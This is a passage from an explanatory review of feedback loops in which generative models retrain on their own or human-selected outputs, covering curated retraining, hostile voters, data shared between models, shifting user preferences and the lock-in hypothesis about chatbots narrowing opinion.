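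Fresh human data is the best-supported remedy for this loop, but it has become harder to buy because some paid workers write with language models. Records of where each text came from would help most when generated data makes up over half of each batch. Developers can keep such records for data they produce or commission, but they have to guess where text from the web came from. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a way to detect generated text in unlabelled training data, a task that earlier studies of collapse did not help with. Turgeman and Tirer still consider reliable detection unsolved.

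An archive of text from before chatbots doesn't need to be screened for generated text, and Schaeffer's group points out that leading developers have already collected such data. But an archive contains nothing about later events. Random exploration, which means deliberately generating outputs that the model would rarely produce, is little use here because sampling more widely cannot restore a fact the model has lost.

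### Retraining on what people chose

People rarely publish everything that a model produces. Midjourney shows four images for each prompt, and JourneyDB, the source of GAN-RM's examples, contains the ones that users then requested at a higher resolution. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a model trains on such selections. The model only has to imitate the chosen images, so the developer needs no reward model and no record of the rejected ones.

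In each round, the current model produces K outputs and a person picks one. The chance of picking an output is proportional to e^r, where r measures how much people like it. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. After training on the picks, the probability of an output x becomes

p_next(x) = p(x) × H(x), where H(x) = average of K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 other outputs)

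H averages 1 over the model's outputs, so an output that people like more than its usual rivals becomes more common, and a less popular one becomes rarer. When K is very large, the formula simplifies to

p_next(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

After t rounds, each output's probability is its starting probability times e^(tr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the optimal policy under RLHF when the drift penalty β equals 1/t. Repeatedly imitating people's choices therefore has the same effect as RLHF with a penalty that weakens every round.

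Consider a model that can produce only two outputs, A and B, and starts by producing each half of the time. It shows users two outputs at once. When the two differ, users choose A 60% of the time. If A's share of the outputs is p, both outputs are A with probability p², and they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A's share of the chosen outputs is

p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

When the model retrains on these choices, A's share rises to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 99% after 20, although two in five users would still pick B over A. The share rises faster when users choose from more outputs. With four outputs on the screen, A would reach 57.5% after one round, and with a very large number it would reach 88% after five.

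Developers can stop the takeover by adding reference data, a fixed set of examples from outside the loop. If 20% of each round's data is reference data with equal amounts of A and B, the new share is 0.1 + 0.8[p + 0.2p(1 − p)]. The share settles at about 68%, where the new share equals p.

| Reference data in each round | A's share after five rounds | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% |
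| 10% | 68% | 79% |
| 20% | 63% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the average of e^r rises to its maximum and the variation in e^r falls to zero. They assume that everyone's choices follow the formula above with the same fixed preferences, and that the model learns the distribution of chosen outputs perfectly. They also assume that r has an upper limit and that the starting model sometimes comes close to it. To prove that the model converges to a particular distribution, they must assume that the starting model sometimes reaches this limit exactly. The final model then produces only the starting model's most popular outputs, in their original proportions. Under these assumptions, selection cannot create an output that the starting model could never have produced.

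Another theorem covers models that start from the reference distribution and keep training on a mixture of chosen outputs and reference data. People like the outputs of such a model more, on average, than the reference examples. The proof that the model also stays close to those examples requires the ratio of chosen to reference data to be below 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of options people choose from. With two options, chosen outputs must make up less than half of the data, and with four options less than a quarter. The example with 20% reference data falls outside this guarantee, but it has only two possible outputs, so the result can be calculated directly.

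The researchers tested their theory in simulations with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier simulated the users. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 images, then trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the simulated users favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. When they favoured images that the classifier recognised with confidence, the classes also became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Adding two real images for every selected one kept the classes roughly even, while the average score still rose.

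Random exploration can replace reference data in this loop, but only if it reaches outputs that selection has made rare. Suppose the developer fills 20% of each round's data with unselected outputs from the current model. A's share then grows by 0.16p(1 − p) per round instead of 0.2p(1 − p). It reaches 69% after five rounds and still approaches 100%. If the developer instead makes the model produce A and B equally often for that 20%, the result is the same as with reference data.

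Records of rejected outputs prevent a different mistake, which is treating A's share of the chosen outputs as a measure of how strongly users prefer it. In the sixth round without reference data, 77% of the chosen outputs are A, which could be mistaken for a strong preference. The pairs of chosen and rejected outputs would show that users still choose A over B only 60% of the time. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn a score gap of 0.41 in every round, however common A had become. Most shared image collections lack these records because they keep only the chosen images.

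### Hostile voters and models that share data

Users can also deliberately spoil a model through the outputs they select. In the two-output example, if 20% of users always choose B and the rest still choose A 60% of the time, A wins only 48% of the comparisons with B, so its share shrinks every round. Attackers must make up just over a sixth of users to reverse a 60% preference, and just over 44% to reverse a 90% one. Users who click at random cannot reverse a preference, but they slow its effect.

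A 2025 paper by Wei and Zhang analyses such attacks. According to the summary in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), hostile selection can systematically push a model away from what users want, and real data makes the model more robust. The same happens in the example with 20% attackers, where A eventually disappears without reference data but settles at 46% with 20% reference data. Reference data limits the damage but doesn't restore the honest users' preference, so a developer still has to find the hostile accounts.

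Models also train on each other's outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that each learn from human data, their own outputs and the other model's outputs, with users choosing some of the outputs. They prove that the pair settles into a stable state if human data makes up enough of each round's training data. In that state, training a model on more chosen outputs can lower its score with its own users, which never happens to a single model under Ferbach's assumptions.

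Suppose a second model's users choose B over A 60% of the time, while the first model's users still prefer A. If both models start by producing A half the time, then after one round A makes up 55% of the outputs chosen by the first model's users and 45% of those chosen by the second's. If the first model takes 70% of its chosen outputs from the second model's users and the rest from its own, A makes up 48% of the mixture (0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 45%). Adding more of this data moves the first model away from what its own users like.

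Zhang and colleagues found this reversal in an image experiment with simulated users. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each model trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half chosen. Adding 2,000 chosen images to the warm model's data raised its score when no more than 30% of its generated images came from the cool model, but lowered it at the highest share tested.

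The theorems assume loss functions with a single lowest point, which those of large neural networks do not have. One illustration also breaks the paper's condition for stability, because repeated training with the numbers given would move both the text model and the image model away from the stable point. The colour experiment is better evidence that the reversal can happen, though the two groups of users had directly conflicting tastes. In another experiment, two small language models, one summarising long articles and the other rephrasing short texts, learned only from each other's material. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed.

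To prevent such a reversal, a developer could record which product's users chose each output and give less weight to choices made for another purpose. This is feasible within one company, but on the open web a developer can't distinguish an image that someone selected for its cool colours from any other published image.

### When outputs change what people prefer

So far, users' preferences have stayed fixed. Wei and colleagues let them move towards whatever the model produces. They describe each output by a list of features, such as the probability that an image shows a cat, and describe users by how much they like each feature. After every round, the users change according to

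new preference = (1 − a) × old preference + a × average features of the latest outputs

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly tastes follow the model. Users then choose among the next outputs, and the model retrains on their choices.

Without reference data, this system has a possible end state for every output, in which the model produces only that output and users prefer it. Wei and colleagues prove that the system will reach this state for an output with a large enough early lead, provided that no other output has identical features. Two populations with the same capacity to like something could therefore end up with different favourites if their models started differently.

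In a simplified version of the two-output example, suppose that users have no lasting preference and choose A over B with a probability equal to A's current share. If A starts at 55%, its share rises to 83% after five rounds and eventually to 100%, while if it starts at 45%, its share falls to 17% after five rounds and eventually to zero. If 20% of each round is reference data, split evenly between A and B, A's share still settles at one of two levels, about 85% or 15%. A returns to 50% from any starting point only when reference data makes up at least a third of each round.

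Wei and colleagues prove a similar result for their own system. If chosen outputs make up a small enough share of the data, the system has a single end state, regardless of where it starts. The guarantee requires that share to be less than 0.3%, even if users never chose any output over another more than 88% of the time. Because the proof relies on worst-case estimates, larger shares may also lead to a single end state, but the theorem does not cover them.

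The researchers' simulations used far larger shares of chosen data. In one series on CIFAR-10, simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, and the model trained only on images they chose. Aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the training data was real, all ten classes stayed roughly equal with either initial preference. For users who responded this strongly, the theorem applies only if chosen data makes up less than one part in ten billion of the training data, so the experiment supports the idea but does not test the theorem.

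The tests also provide little evidence about changing tastes. Preferences moved only 1% of the distance to the latest outputs in each round, so about 82% of the original preference was left after 20 rounds. Most of the takeover came from users selecting what they had liked from the start, as in Ferbach's simulations. Wei and colleagues report that faster adaptation did not change the overall pattern, but all the changes in preference were simulated.

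They also looked for the cheapest reference data that would protect rare kinds of output. In a simulation, they gave each class an invented cost and aimed to keep each of four expensive classes at 8% or more of the output. They compared an even mixture of classes with one their algorithm designed.

| Reference data | Chosen outputs in training data | Cost | Output share of the four protected classes |
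|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| Even mixture | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Designed mixture | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The designed mixture met the target for about a third less than the even mixture that also met it. The algorithm must be given the features that matter and the minimum share each should have. Assuming these are known is harmless for photographs of frogs and lorries, but for political opinions or ways of speaking, whoever chose the reference data would be deciding which views to keep common.

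### Evidence from real users

This kind of loop requires generated outputs to change people and those people to then influence the next model. Researchers have better evidence for the first step. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which language models altered the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing, and in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions. They also cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that generative AI helped individual writers be creative but made their work more alike. None of these findings shows that the changes persist or feed into later models.

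*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. Over time, a population could lose its variety of opinion and come to firmly hold false beliefs. The paper offers a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

In the theorem, one chatbot and N − 1 users estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy observations and also learns from the chatbot, which learns from all of them. Neither side realises that the other is partly repeating its own earlier opinion, so both count the same evidence again. If the chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's a weight of λ₂, the group locks in when

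(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Confidence then grows faster than new observations can correct it. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

This condition may be harder to meet than it looks, depending on how the chatbot combines beliefs. If it averaged them, each of the N − 1 users would have a weight of 1/(N − 1), and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people give less weight to each member of a larger group. They also note that fact-checking and knowledge a chatbot gains without human data both work against lock-in. The theorem also defines any estimate other than the exact truth as false and does not give the size of the error.

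The simulation gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano opinions from an online debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their opinions. On every topic, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and the copies all shared one model's tendencies, so the result shows a possible mechanism but not how people would behave.

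For field evidence, Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' messages were in 837,989 WildChat conversations over a year, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of either model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant, and neither used the main measure.

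Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why variety dropped. The data record what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. A new version could also change which tasks people bring to the site. The researchers also do not know whether later GPT models were trained on WildChat conversations. They assume that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general, so similar conversations would have been in the training data.

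*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. It found differences between WildChat users and users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and warns that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. It also found that individual users' behaviour is persistent. It cites other work on WildChat in which people's opening messages became more alike over time and their patterns of expression formed within three to five conversations. A person's messages can therefore become less varied through habit, without the chatbot changing any beliefs.

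Researchers have studied a similar worry about social media for longer, but reviews of this research have not reached a firm conclusion. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments and observational studies in which recommendation systems reinforced people's views, and others that found no such effect. Chatbots may also affect opinion differently, because most people talk to the same few models, whereas a recommendation system selects different material for each person. If chatbots do narrow opinion, they could make views more alike across whole populations instead of dividing people into separate groups.

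The remedies that work for the other loops are weaker here. Fresh human data may come from people whose tastes have already changed. A provenance record can show that a person wrote a sentence, but not where the person's opinion came from. Older human data would keep earlier preferences in the mixture, but it would also hold back changes that people have good reasons to make.

Random exploration is more useful for measuring the problem. Qiu and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies run long randomised experiments, and that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the replies volunteers see. A company could, for instance, give some users a wider range of viewpoints and compare what both groups later write without help. This would show how a chatbot changes its users, but not the effect of the whole loop, because data from both groups would normally train the same next model.
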